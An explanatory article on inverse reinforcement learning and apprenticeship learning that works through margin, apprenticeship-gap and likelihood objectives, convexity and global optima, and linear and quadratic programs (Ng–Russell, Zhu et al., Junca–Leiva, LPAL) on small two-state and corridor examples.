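# Global and local optima in learning rewards from demonstrations

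## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what global and local optima are

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell proposed the problem informally in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

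The usual reason for learning a reward from demonstrations is that people can often do a task without being able to say what they are optimising. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, distance to the next car, the kerb, pedestrians and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write down the weights. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Their paper also introduced a second task, apprenticeship learning, in which the learner has to perform as well as the expert but need not recover the expert's reward.

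Either task becomes an optimisation problem. When the problem is small, a solver can often find the best solution and prove that no other is better. When it is large, the usual method improves a solution in many small steps and stops when no small step improves it further, which may happen far from the best solution.

### The decision process

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $\nu_0$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

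An example with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, is enough for most purposes. Staying always keeps the agent where it is, and moving always takes it to the other state. The agent starts in A, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The expert moves once and then stays in B forever, so its policy is "move" in A and "stay" in B.

Discounting means that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value of a policy from state $s$ is

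$$V^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],$$

and averaging this over starting states gives the policy's overall score, $J_r(\pi)$. The factor $1-\gamma$ is there because the weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. It turns the sum into a weighted average, so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, include the factor. Abbeel and Ng leave it out, and so do many others, which makes their figures larger by $1/(1-\gamma)$, or twice as large in the example.

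Some authors also maximise a reward while others minimise a cost, which is just the negative of the reward, $c(s,a) = -r(s,a)$. Rewards are the natural choice for inferring what the expert wants, and costs are the natural choice for comparing a learner with an expert.

The most useful object in the whole subject is probably the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

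$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

With a discount of $\gamma = 0.5$, the expert's first step in the example, "move" in A, has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^0 = 0.5$. Every later step is "stay" in B, and those steps have weights $0.25, 0.125, \dots$, which add up to 0.5. So the expert spends half its discounted time in A and half in B, even though it leaves A after one step and never returns.

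| Policy | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move once, then stay (the expert) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Each row sums to one. In terms of the occupancy measure, the score of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, $J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so it is linear in that measure. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows that the policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure by dividing, $\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. The division fails in a state that the agent never visits. Junca and Leiva rule that out by giving every state a positive starting probability. The example does not meet their condition. An agent that always stays in A never visits B, so its occupancy measure does not determine what it would do there,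 although this does not affect its score.

Large problems have too many states to list, so people describe states and actions by a short vector of features $\phi(s,a)$. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit something and another whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted averages of these features,

$$f(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

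If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = w\cdot\phi$, then $J_r(\pi) = w\cdot f(\pi)$, where $f(\pi)$ is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same score for any weights. With the single feature "the agent is in B", the expert's feature expectation is 0.5.

### Two tasks and three objectives

Junca and Leiva distinguish IRL from apprenticeship learning. In IRL, the learner has the MDP without its reward, plus information about the expert's policy $\pi_E$, and must find a reward under which $\pi_E$ is optimal. In apprenticeship learning, it must find a policy that matches or outperforms $\pi_E$ under a reward that stays unknown. IRL therefore produces a reward that can be optimised again in a new environment, while apprenticeship learning produces a policy for this environment. Syed and colleagues point out that the apprentice's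 policy may look nothing like the expert's, and that the goal is to do at least as well as the expert because the learner can't search for the best policy under an unknown reward.

To turn either task into something a computer can solve, one has to say what counts as a good answer. The margin, which Ng and Russell proposed, scores a reward by how clearly the expert's actions beat the alternatives. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write it for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $v(s)$ be the plain discounted sum of rewards under the expert's policy, without the factor $1-\gamma$. Then the margin is

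$$M(r) = \sum_s \Big( \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi_E(s))\,v(s') - \max_{a\neq\pi_E(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big).$$

Each term in the outer sum is the expected value of the next state under the expert's action minus the same quantity for the best rival action. The expert is optimal exactly when no term is negative. In the two-state example, if the reward is 1 on B and 0 on A, then $v(B) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ and $v(A) = 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. In both states the expert's action leads to B and the other action leads to A, so each state contributes $2 - 1 = 1$ and the margin is 2. Doubling the reward would double the margin, so the problem needs a limit on the size of rewards to keep the margin from growing indefinitely.

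Apprenticeship learning calls for a different score, since its output is a policy. The learner assumes that the true cost lies somewhere in a known set $\mathcal{C}$, the cost class, and looks at the cost in that class that makes it look worst beside the expert. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, minimise this quantity, the apprenticeship gap. With normalised occupancy measures it is

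$$\delta_{\mathcal{C}}(\pi,\pi_E) = \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

If the gap is positive, the learner does worse than the expert under some cost in the class. If the gap is zero or negative, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every cost in the class, including the true cost if the class contains it.

Suppose the class contains a cost of 1 for being in A, a cost of 1 for being in B, and every weighted average of the two. The worst case is then always one of the two basic costs. A learner that always stays spends all its time in A, while the expert spends half its time there, so the learner's gap is 1/2. A learner that always moves has a gap of $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$, and a copy of the expert has a gap of zero. The gap can also be negative. If the class contains only the cost of being in A, and the expert is a poor one who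 always moves, then a learner that moves once and stays in B does better than the expert, with a gap of $1/2 - 2/3 = -1/6$. A negative gap depends on the class specifying which states are bad. Ho and colleagues also consider a class that allows weights of either sign on the basic costs, as long as the weight vector has length at most 1. The gap then equals the straight-line distance between the two vectors of feature expectations, which cannot be negative, so the best a learner can do is match the expert's feature expectations.

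The third objective is statistical. It asks how probable the demonstrations would be if the expert were optimising a given reward, allowing for some randomness in the expert's choices. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, set it up as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\mathcal{H}_\pi(s_t)+r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

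The parameters $\theta$ determine the reward. The inner problem is to find the policy that an agent with that reward would follow if it also received a bonus for entropy, $\mathcal{H}_\pi(s)$, a measure of how spread out its choices are in state $s$. The bonus makes the inner solution unique and gives every action some probability, so one odd move by the expert does not give the whole demonstration zero probability. The likelihood of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, but these do not depend on $\theta$ and can be left out of the objective. In practice, one averages over a finite set of recorded trajectories, as *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does.

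In the same example, let the reward be $\theta$ in B and 0 in A. Both states offer the same two destinations, so being in B is worth exactly $\theta$ more than being in A, and discounting halves that difference when the agent chooses where to go next. The agent therefore heads for B with probability $\sigma(\theta/2)$ in both states, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the log-likelihood of the expert's behaviour is $2\log\sigma(\theta/2)$. At $\theta = 0$ the agent chooses either destination with equal probability, and the log-likelihood is about $-1.39$. At $\theta = 4$ it picks the expert's action 88% of the time, and the log-likelihood is about $-0.25$. As $\theta$ grows, the log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero but never reaches it, because the expert always heads for B and a larger $\theta$ makes that choice more probable. So this objective, too, has a maximum only if the reward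 is capped.

### Global and local optima

In this example, a curve's height is the quantity to minimise and its horizontal position is the choice being made. From left to right, the curve drops into a shallow valley at position 2, with height 3, then climbs to a crest at position 4. It then falls into a deeper valley at position 8, with height 1, and rises from there on.

Position 8 is the global optimum because no other allowed choice is lower. Position 2 is a local optimum because it is lower than everything near it, though position 8 is lower still. A solver that stops at position 2 has an optimisation gap of 2, the difference in height between the two positions. A stationary point is any place where the slope gives no direction of improvement. This curve has three, at positions 2 and 8 and at the crest at position 4, which is also flat. A method that follows the slope downhill from position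 3 stops in the shallow valley at position 2, where the slope doesn't indicate that a lower point exists. If it starts from position 5, it ends in the deep valley at position 8.

In a convex problem, every local optimum is also global, so once a solver reaches one, no better solution exists. A curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, as with the curve of a bowl. A convex problem minimises such a function over a set of choices that contains every point between any two of its members. If the bottom of the curve is flat, there may be many equally good solutions. Local optima are also global when maximising a concave function, which is shaped like a dome, over the same kind of set.

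Whether the three objectives are convex depends largely on what the solver varies. The margin is concave in the reward, and Zhu and colleagues use this to solve for it exactly. The apprenticeship gap is a maximum of linear functions of the occupancy measure, so it is convex if the solver works with occupancy measures directly. Ho and colleagues instead vary the parameters of a policy, often the weights of a neural network, and guarantee only a local minimum. Zeng and colleagues prove that the likelihood is concave when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so any stationary point is a global optimum. That argument does not apply to neural-network rewards, for which Zhang and colleagues show global optimality only for certain network structures. Zhu and colleagues judge that most IRL formulations in use are not convex.

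"Optimal" here means optimal for the chosen objective. If the objective in the two-state example is the margin, and rewards can range from $-1$ to 1, the global optimum puts $-1$ on A and 1 on B, with a margin of 4. This holds even if the expert's true reward was 0 on A and 1 on B, which has a margin of only 2. The solver correctly maximises the margin, but the margin is just a rule for picking one of the many rewards that explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that this ambiguity remains even for someone who knows the optimal behaviour perfectly. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their apprenticeship learning algorithm may never find the expert's true reward, because their guarantee concerns only the learner's performance.

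### Local solutions and locally optimal demonstrators

In this literature, "local" can also describe the demonstration rather than where a solver stops. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, describe a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route to the destination. Any small change to the driver's path would make it worse, though a quite different path would be better, so the path is a local optimum under the driver's own reward. Their method, a form of IRL for continuous motion, handles such demonstrations by using only the shape of the reward near the demonstrated path. They note that this local view is a disadvantage when planning a route but an advantage when learning from someone whose route was not the best.

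When a learning algorithm is stuck in a local optimum, a better solver or starting point can fix the problem. Better search doesn't help when the demonstrator is only locally optimal, because the method wrongly assumes that the expert is globally optimal. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which the search succeeds but the reward it finds is useless. In many behavioural experiments, an animal pursues one subgoal after another, so it may head left from a given spot at one moment and right from the same spot later. Each stretch of behaviour makes sense for its own subgoal, but the stretches conflict when a single reward has to account for all of them. Given such data, the exact margin method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere, a true global optimum under which all policies are equally good. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the record where the subgoal changes and fit a separate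 reward to each piece, requiring the expert to be optimal only among the states visited in that piece.

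## Solving for a reward exactly when the expert's policy is known

In the easiest version of the problem, the learner knows everything except the reward: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the action the expert takes in every state. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* how to use linear inequalities to describe every reward under which such an expert is optimal. They then picked one of those rewards with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Off-the-shelf solvers find the global optimum of such a program.

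### The conditions on the reward

The derivation starts from Bellman optimality, the standard test of whether a policy is optimal. A policy passes if, in every state, its action does at least as well as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. Checking one-step departures is enough because if none of them helps, longer ones don't either.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The agent then collects $r(s)$ in state $s$ whichever action it takes, so $r(s)$ drops out of the comparison between actions. Oh shows this line by line in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The comparison then depends only on the expected value of the next state. To keep the notation short, Zhu and colleagues relabel the actions so that the expert's choice has the same name in every state. In the two-state example, the labels become "go to B", which the expert always chooses, and "go to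 A", which it never chooses.

Let $P_E$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's action, $P_a$ the same matrix for a rival action $a$, and $v$ the list of state values under the expert's policy, again without the factor $1-\gamma$. The expert is optimal when $P_E v \ge P_a v$ in every row and for every rival. The values satisfy $v = r + \gamma P_E v$, which gives $v = (I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}r$, and the inverse always exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. Substituting for $v$ leaves a condition on the reward alone:

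$$(P_E - P_a)(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}\,r \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every rival action } a.$$

Only $r$ is unknown in this expression, so each row is one linear inequality in $r$. With $m$ states and $k$ actions, there are $m(k-1)$ inequalities.

In the two-state example, $v(B) = 2r(B)$ and $v(A) = r(A) + r(B)$. The expert's action leads to B from either state and the rival action leads to A, so both inequalities require $v(B) \ge v(A)$, which simplifies to $r(B) \ge r(A)$. We can learn nothing more about the reward from the expert's behaviour. Suppose the true reward is 0 on A and 1 on B, written $(0,1)$. It meets the condition, but so do $(-1,1)$, $(5,6)$ and any reward that gives A and B the same value. Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, note that the zero reward satisfies the inequalities whatever the expert does.

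### Choosing one reward

Something else has to select a reward from this set. Ng and Russell maximise the margin, with a cap on the size of the reward. They also prefer rewards that are zero in most states, on the grounds that a simple explanation is better than a complicated one. The full problem is

$$\max_r\; M(r) - \lambda\sum_s |r(s)| \quad\text{subject to the conditions above and } -r_{\max}\le r(s)\le r_{\max}.$$

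The penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how much each unit of reward is penalized. Both preferences are heuristics, as Ng and Russell call them, and the demonstrations provide no evidence for or against them.

In the two-state example the margin is $2r(B) - 2r(A)$. With rewards capped at 1 in absolute value and no penalty, the largest possible margin is 4, reached at $r(A)=-1$ and $r(B)=1$. Every allowed reward has $r(B)\le 1$ and $-r(A)\le 1$, so doubling both inequalities and adding them gives $2r(B)-2r(A)\le 4$. A linear-programming solver finds the multipliers for such a proof (here 2 and 2) along with the solution, so anyone can check the result without trusting the solver.

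With the penalty included, raising $r(B)$ by one unit, or lowering $r(A)$ by one, adds 2 to the margin and $\lambda$ to the penalty. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the margin grows faster than the penalty, so the answer stays at $(-1,1)$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the answer is $(0,0)$. If $\lambda$ is exactly 2, every reward with $r(A)$ between $-1$ and 0 and $r(B)$ between 0 and 1 is a solution. These include the true reward $(0,1)$, which is not a solution for any other $\lambda$.

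The example is too small to show what the penalty is for, but a corridor of three states is large enough. The agent can go left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into either end. The expert always goes right. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the margin is $3r(3) - r(2) - 2r(1)$, and the solution changes with the penalty weight as follows.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | $r(1)$ | $r(2)$ | $r(3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
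| below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A state keeps its reward only while each unit of that reward adds more to the margin than $\lambda$ subtracts. When $\lambda$ is just below the value that makes every reward zero, the solution rewards reaching the right-hand end, which most people would describe as the expert's goal.

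Zhu and colleagues recommend a penalty weight in that last stretch. They derive a threshold and show that the zero reward is a solution at any weight equal to or above it. When the margin is a single linear function, as in both examples, the threshold is the largest coefficient in absolute value, so it is 2 in the two-state problem and 3 in the corridor. Their proof leaves out the optimality conditions, which in other problems may make the answer zero at a smaller weight. They search for the weight by bisection. They solve the problem at the middle of an interval, move the upper end down to that point if the best objective value is zero and the lower end up to it if it isn't, and stop when the interval is narrow enough. The cap needs no tuning because it only rescales the answer.

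Their tuning code allows only rewards of zero or more. In the two-state example this gives $(0,1)$, which matches the true reward only by luck. If the true reward had been $(-1,0)$, so that the expert wanted to leave A and was indifferent to B, its behaviour would have been identical and the code would still have returned $(0,1)$.

### Why the problem is convex

The values $v$ are linear in $r$ because the expert's policy is fixed, which also fixes the matrix inverse. If the solver also had to find the policy, the inverse would change with it, and the equations would contain products of unknowns.

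With the policy fixed, the set of allowed rewards is convex. If an expert is optimal under two rewards, it is also optimal under any average of them, since averaging preserves the linear inequalities that define optimality. The objective is concave. In each state, the margin is the smallest of the expert's leads over its rivals. Each lead is a linear function of the reward, and the smallest of several linear functions is concave, just as the lowest of several straight lines at each point traces a roof shape. Adding up the margins and subtracting the penalty keeps the function concave, so any local maximum is global.

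A linear-programming solver can't handle a minimum directly, so Zhu and colleagues add an unknown for each state. It is written here as $t(s)$, with the sign reversed from theirs, and represents a lead that the expert is guaranteed to have in state $s$. The program requires $t(s)$ to be no larger than the lead over any single rival and maximises the sum of all the $t(s)$, which raises each one to the smallest lead in its state. Including the limits on the reward, there are $2mk$ inequalities, or 2,560 for a grid of 256 states with five actions. Zhu and colleagues write the problem in about thirty lines for CVXPY, a Python package that translates convex problems into the form solvers require.

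Their motive is reproducibility. Psychologists and neuroscientists use IRL to estimate what drives an animal's behaviour, then design further experiments around the estimate. If a gradient method gives two laboratories different rewards from the same data, the later experiments are in doubt. An exact solver removes most of this risk, but ties remain possible. Convexity guarantees that two solvers reach the same objective value, but at $\lambda = 2$ in the two-state example they could still return quite different rewards.

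### Two tests on grids

Zhu and colleagues first tried the method on a 16 by 16 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 10% of the time it picks one of these five actions at random. They gave the solver the optimal policy for a known reward, with $\lambda = 2$ and a cap of 100. The solver took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor, without exploiting the many zeros in the transition matrices. They say other IRL algorithms generally take minutes on problems of this size, but they did not run any for comparison.

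The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one. This measure ignores overall scale, which suits a method whose cap is arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues say a random reward would have a similarity of about zero. This holds if the rewards are as often negative as positive, but two unrelated rewards with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. The 0.85 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the signs of the entries.

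The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of states. Ties probably explain the mismatches in the rest. The constraints require the expert's action to be at least as good as any other in every state, but not strictly better. A reward can therefore satisfy all of them and still produce a different policy if the planner breaks ties differently from the expert.

For demonstrations that conflict with one another, Zhu and colleagues used a 48 by 48 grid on which a "greedy snake" chases a single reward, which moves elsewhere each time the snake reaches it. The record has 2,022 actions, and the reward changes location 48 times. To fit a separate reward to each stretch between changes, they restricted the transition matrices to the states visited in that stretch and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If an action always led outside the visited set, they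 treated it as bumping into a wall.

In every stretch, the state with the largest estimated reward was the true location, and the resulting policy matched 94% of the snake's actions. Each stretch took about 9 milliseconds to solve, but an average stretch has only about 42 actions and so very few states. The solver also received the times at which the reward moved. The reward moves when the snake reaches it, so anyone who knows those times could more or less infer the location from where each stretch ends. Zhu and colleagues say they supplied the times for convenience and point to methods for estimating them, but a test with estimated times would have been much more informative.

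### All the costs that explain the expert

Junca and Leiva derive the same kind of conditions from inverse optimisation, the general problem of finding an objective that makes an observed solution optimal. They work with costs, which may depend on the action as well as the state, and allow the expert's policy to be stochastic. They start from the linear program that finds the minimum-cost occupancy measure in an MDP. Syed and colleagues' apprenticeship learning method is based on the same program.

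Every linear program has a companion, its dual. Here the dual has one unknown $u(s)$ per state, and at the optimum $u(s)$ is the lowest cost achievable from $s$. Define the extra cost of an action as

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,c(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s') - u(s).$$

This is what the agent loses by taking action $a$ once and behaving optimally afterwards. A cost function $c$ makes the expert optimal exactly when some choice of $u$ satisfies

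$$d(s,a)\ge 0 \;\text{ for all } s,a, \qquad \sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,d(s,a) = 0.$$

The equation on the right is complementary slackness. The terms in its sum are nonnegative and add up to zero, so every term must be zero. Any action the expert uses therefore has no extra cost. The two-state expert moves from A and stays in B, so those two actions must have zero extra cost. If costs depend only on the state, this gives $u(B) = c(B)$ and $u(A) = \tfrac12 c(A) + \tfrac12 c(B)$. The two unused actions then both require $c(A)\ge c(B)$, which is the earlier condition with the sign reversed.

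Both conditions are jointly linear in $c$ and $u$, so if the cost class is convex, the set of costs that explain the expert is also convex. Junca and Leiva call this the inverse-feasible set. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that different costs can explain the same expert, so choosing one from the set requires a further rule.

### Quadratic programs

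Junca and Leiva start from a prior guess $\hat c$ at the cost and choose the cost in the set that is closest to it. This means minimising a sum of squares subject to linear constraints, which is a convex quadratic program. The program has only one solution because the squared distance curves upwards in every direction.

If the guess for the two-state example is a cost of 1 on A and 0 on B, it already satisfies $c(A)\ge c(B)$, so the program returns it unchanged. If the guess is instead 0 on A and 1 on B, the closest allowed cost is $\tfrac12$ on both, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either state. A guess that contradicts the demonstrations is generally projected onto the edge of the allowed set, where the expert's actions may only tie with the alternatives. Unlike projection, the margin objective pushes the answer away from this edge.

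Qiao and Beling had arrived at nearly the same program in 2011 from Bayesian statistics. They start with a Gaussian distribution over rewards, with mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and assume that the expert never errs. The demonstrations then rule out every reward that fails Ng and Russell's inequalities and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The most probable remaining reward minimises $\tfrac12(r-\mu_r)^\top\Sigma_r^{-1}(r-\mu_r)$ subject to the inequalities. If the prior mean is zero, the solution is again the zero reward, so the method needs an informative prior mean. (Qiao and Beling write the inequalities as strict, which excludes zero, but then the allowed rewards can be arbitrarily close to zero and none is the minimum.)

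Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version that keeps a margin and tolerates mistakes. The reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta = \theta\cdot\phi$. The expert's action must beat each rival by at least 1, but the program may fall short by an amount $\xi_{sa}\ge 0$ if it pays for the shortfall:

$$\min_{\theta,V,\xi}\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 + C\sum_{s}\sum_{a\ne\pi_E(s)}\xi_{sa}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_s \ge r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V_{s'}+1-\xi_{sa},$$

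where $V$ is again the expert's own value function, tied to $r_\theta$ by linear equations. With one feature per state, the answer in the two-state example is $(-C, C)$ for a price $C$ up to 1 and $(-1,1)$ for any higher price. The reward shrinks smoothly as the price falls. Under Ng and Russell's penalty it stays at full size and then vanishes.

### When the exact method fails

Even small mistakes by the expert can rule out every informative cost under these conditions. Suppose the two-state expert stays in A 5% of the time by accident and otherwise behaves as before. It now uses both actions in A, so complementary slackness requires both to be optimal, which forces $c(A) = c(B)$. Only constant costs satisfy this, and they don't explain why the expert heads for B the other 95% of the time. Conflicting subgoals can have the same effect.

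Junca and Leiva say that their projection becomes infeasible when the expert is suboptimal. Strictly, this is true only if the cost class excludes constant costs, since every policy is optimal under those. If the class includes them, the program is still feasible but may return something useless. Junca and Leiva therefore replace the equation with a penalty for violating it. The relaxed program minimises $\alpha\|c-\hat c\|^2$ plus the amount by which the expert's cost exceeds the lowest possible, and a larger $\alpha$ gives the guess more weight relative to the demonstrations. For the careless expert, with a guess of 1 on A and 0 on B, $\alpha = 1$ and each state's cost counted once, the strict projection returns $\tfrac12$ on both states, while the relaxed program returns about 0.994 and 0.006. The relaxed problem is still convex, so it keeps the guarantee of a global optimum, but its answer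 depends heavily on the guess.

Even when the expert makes no mistakes, recordings rarely cover every state. As a makeshift fix, Qiao and Beling suggest averaging the transition probabilities over all actions in unobserved states. Ng and Russell's separate algorithm for recordings, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, keeps a list of candidate policies and solves a linear program for the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of them. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that reward, adds that policy to the list, and repeats. Each linear program has an exact solution, but every round also requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the algorithm an important first step that was not very practical.

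All of these programs also take the transition probabilities as given. If the probabilities are wrong, the solver returns a certified optimum for the wrong environment. The probabilities can be estimated from samples, but Junca and Leiva report that the data needed to learn the whole set of feasible costs grows steeply with the number of states.

Memory is another limit. The code from Zhu and colleagues inverts a dense matrix with one row and one column per state. At 8 bytes per entry, this matrix takes about half a megabyte for the 16 by 16 grid and about 34 GB for a 256 by 256 grid, which has 65,536 states. The code also stores another matrix of the same size for each rival action.

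Much of this is avoidable. Dong's program keeps the state values as unknowns and links them to the reward with equations, so it needs no inverse, and Ng and Russell's program can be rewritten in the same way. On the large grid, each action leads to at most five states, so the transition matrices for all five actions hold about 1.6 million nonzero numbers in total, compared with 4.3 billion entries in the inverse. The rewritten problem is still a linear program with the same solutions. But it also has an unknown for every state, and a robot arm with six joints and 100 positions per joint has a trillion states, even without counting velocities.

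## Solving exactly for a policy at least as good as the expert's

If an expert makes mistakes 5% of the time, there may be no informative cost function that explains its behaviour. Apprenticeship learning can still handle such an expert because it requires only a policy that does at least as well, which the learner can always get by copying the expert, mistakes included. In a small MDP, a single linear program computes exactly how much better the learner can do without knowing the true cost.

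### A game against the worst cost

Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* treats the problem as a two-player zero-sum game. The learner chooses a policy to make the apprenticeship gap small, and an opponent then chooses a cost function from the class to make it large.

The cost class consists of weighted averages of $n$ known costs $c_1,\dots,c_n$, called basis costs. The true cost is $c_w = \sum_i w_i c_i$, with unknown weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. Let $J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)$ be the expected cost of a policy under the $i$-th basis cost. The gap under $c_w$ is then a weighted average of the $n$ separate gaps, and an average can't exceed its largest member. The opponent therefore loses nothing by putting all the weight on one basis cost:

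$$\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)=\max_{i}\;\big(J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi_E)\big).$$

The class has infinitely many costs, but $n$ comparisons are enough to find the worst.

This example uses the two-state problem again, with a poor expert who moves at every step. One basis cost is 1 for each step spent in A, and the other is 1 for each move. The expert's costs are 2/3 and 1. The table gives the gap of each deterministic policy.

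| Learner's policy | Gap in time in A | Gap in moves | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Move once, then stay | −1/6 | −1/2 | −1/6 |
| Always move (the expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Move once, then stay" has the lowest worst case, at $-1/6$. Randomising between policies might do better, so the table doesn't show that this policy is the best. Tabulating policies also becomes impractical for larger problems, because $m$ states and $k$ actions give $k^m$ deterministic policies. A 16 by 16 grid with four actions has about $10^{154}$ policies.

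The game shows why the best gap is never positive. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game's value stays the same if the opponent has to commit to a cost first, provided both players can randomise. The learner could then plan for that cost, and the best policy for a known cost is at least as good as the expert's.

### The linear program

Syed and colleagues avoid listing policies by solving for the occupancy measure. Solving for the policy's probabilities would be harder, because costs are not linear in them. If the agent in the two-state problem leaves A with probability $p$ at each step and always stays in B, it spends a share $1/(1+p)$ of its time in A and makes $p/(1+p)$ moves. The first expression is convex in $p$ and the second is concave. Both costs are sums of entries in the occupancy measure.

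The solver needs a way to tell occupancy measures from arbitrary lists of numbers. The Bellman flow constraints do this. They require the discounted time spent in each state to equal the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states and from the state itself. With $g$ as the gap, the whole problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\mu,\,g}\quad & g\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)-J_i(\pi_E)\le g && \text{for each basis cost } i,\\
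& \sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a') && \text{for each state } s,\\
& \mu(s,a)\ge 0 && \text{for each } s,a.
\end{aligned}$$

Syed and colleagues call the method LPAL, for linear programming apprenticeship learning. They use rewards instead of costs and omit the factor $1-\gamma$, but the program is the same. It has $mk+1$ unknowns, $m$ equations, $n$ inequalities for the basis costs and $mk$ sign constraints. For the 16 by 16 grid, this means solving for 1,025 unknowns with 256 equations instead of searching through $10^{154}$ policies.

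As before, dividing each entry of $\mu$ by its state's total gives a policy, and any action will do in a state whose total is zero. Syed and colleagues prove that this policy's occupancy measure is $\mu$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, a fixed policy's flow equations have only one solution. Both $\mu$ and the policy's occupancy measure solve them, so the two are equal. The program therefore covers every stationary policy, including random ones, and its optimum is global.

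The two-state program is small enough to solve by hand. The flow constraint for A is

$$\mu(A,\text{stay})+\mu(A,\text{move})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(\mu(A,\text{stay})+\mu(B,\text{move})\big).$$

The right-hand side is at least 1/2, so every policy spends at least half its time in A, and $g$ can't be lower than $1/2-2/3=-1/6$. To reach this value, the agent must never stay in A and never move from B. The constraint for B then gives $\mu(B,\text{stay})=1/2$. The optimal policy is "move once, then stay", with costs $(1/2, 1/2)$, and randomising doesn't improve on it. The apprentice beats the expert by 1/6 on time in A, by 1/2 on moves, and by an amount between 1/6 and 1/2 on any mixture of the two.

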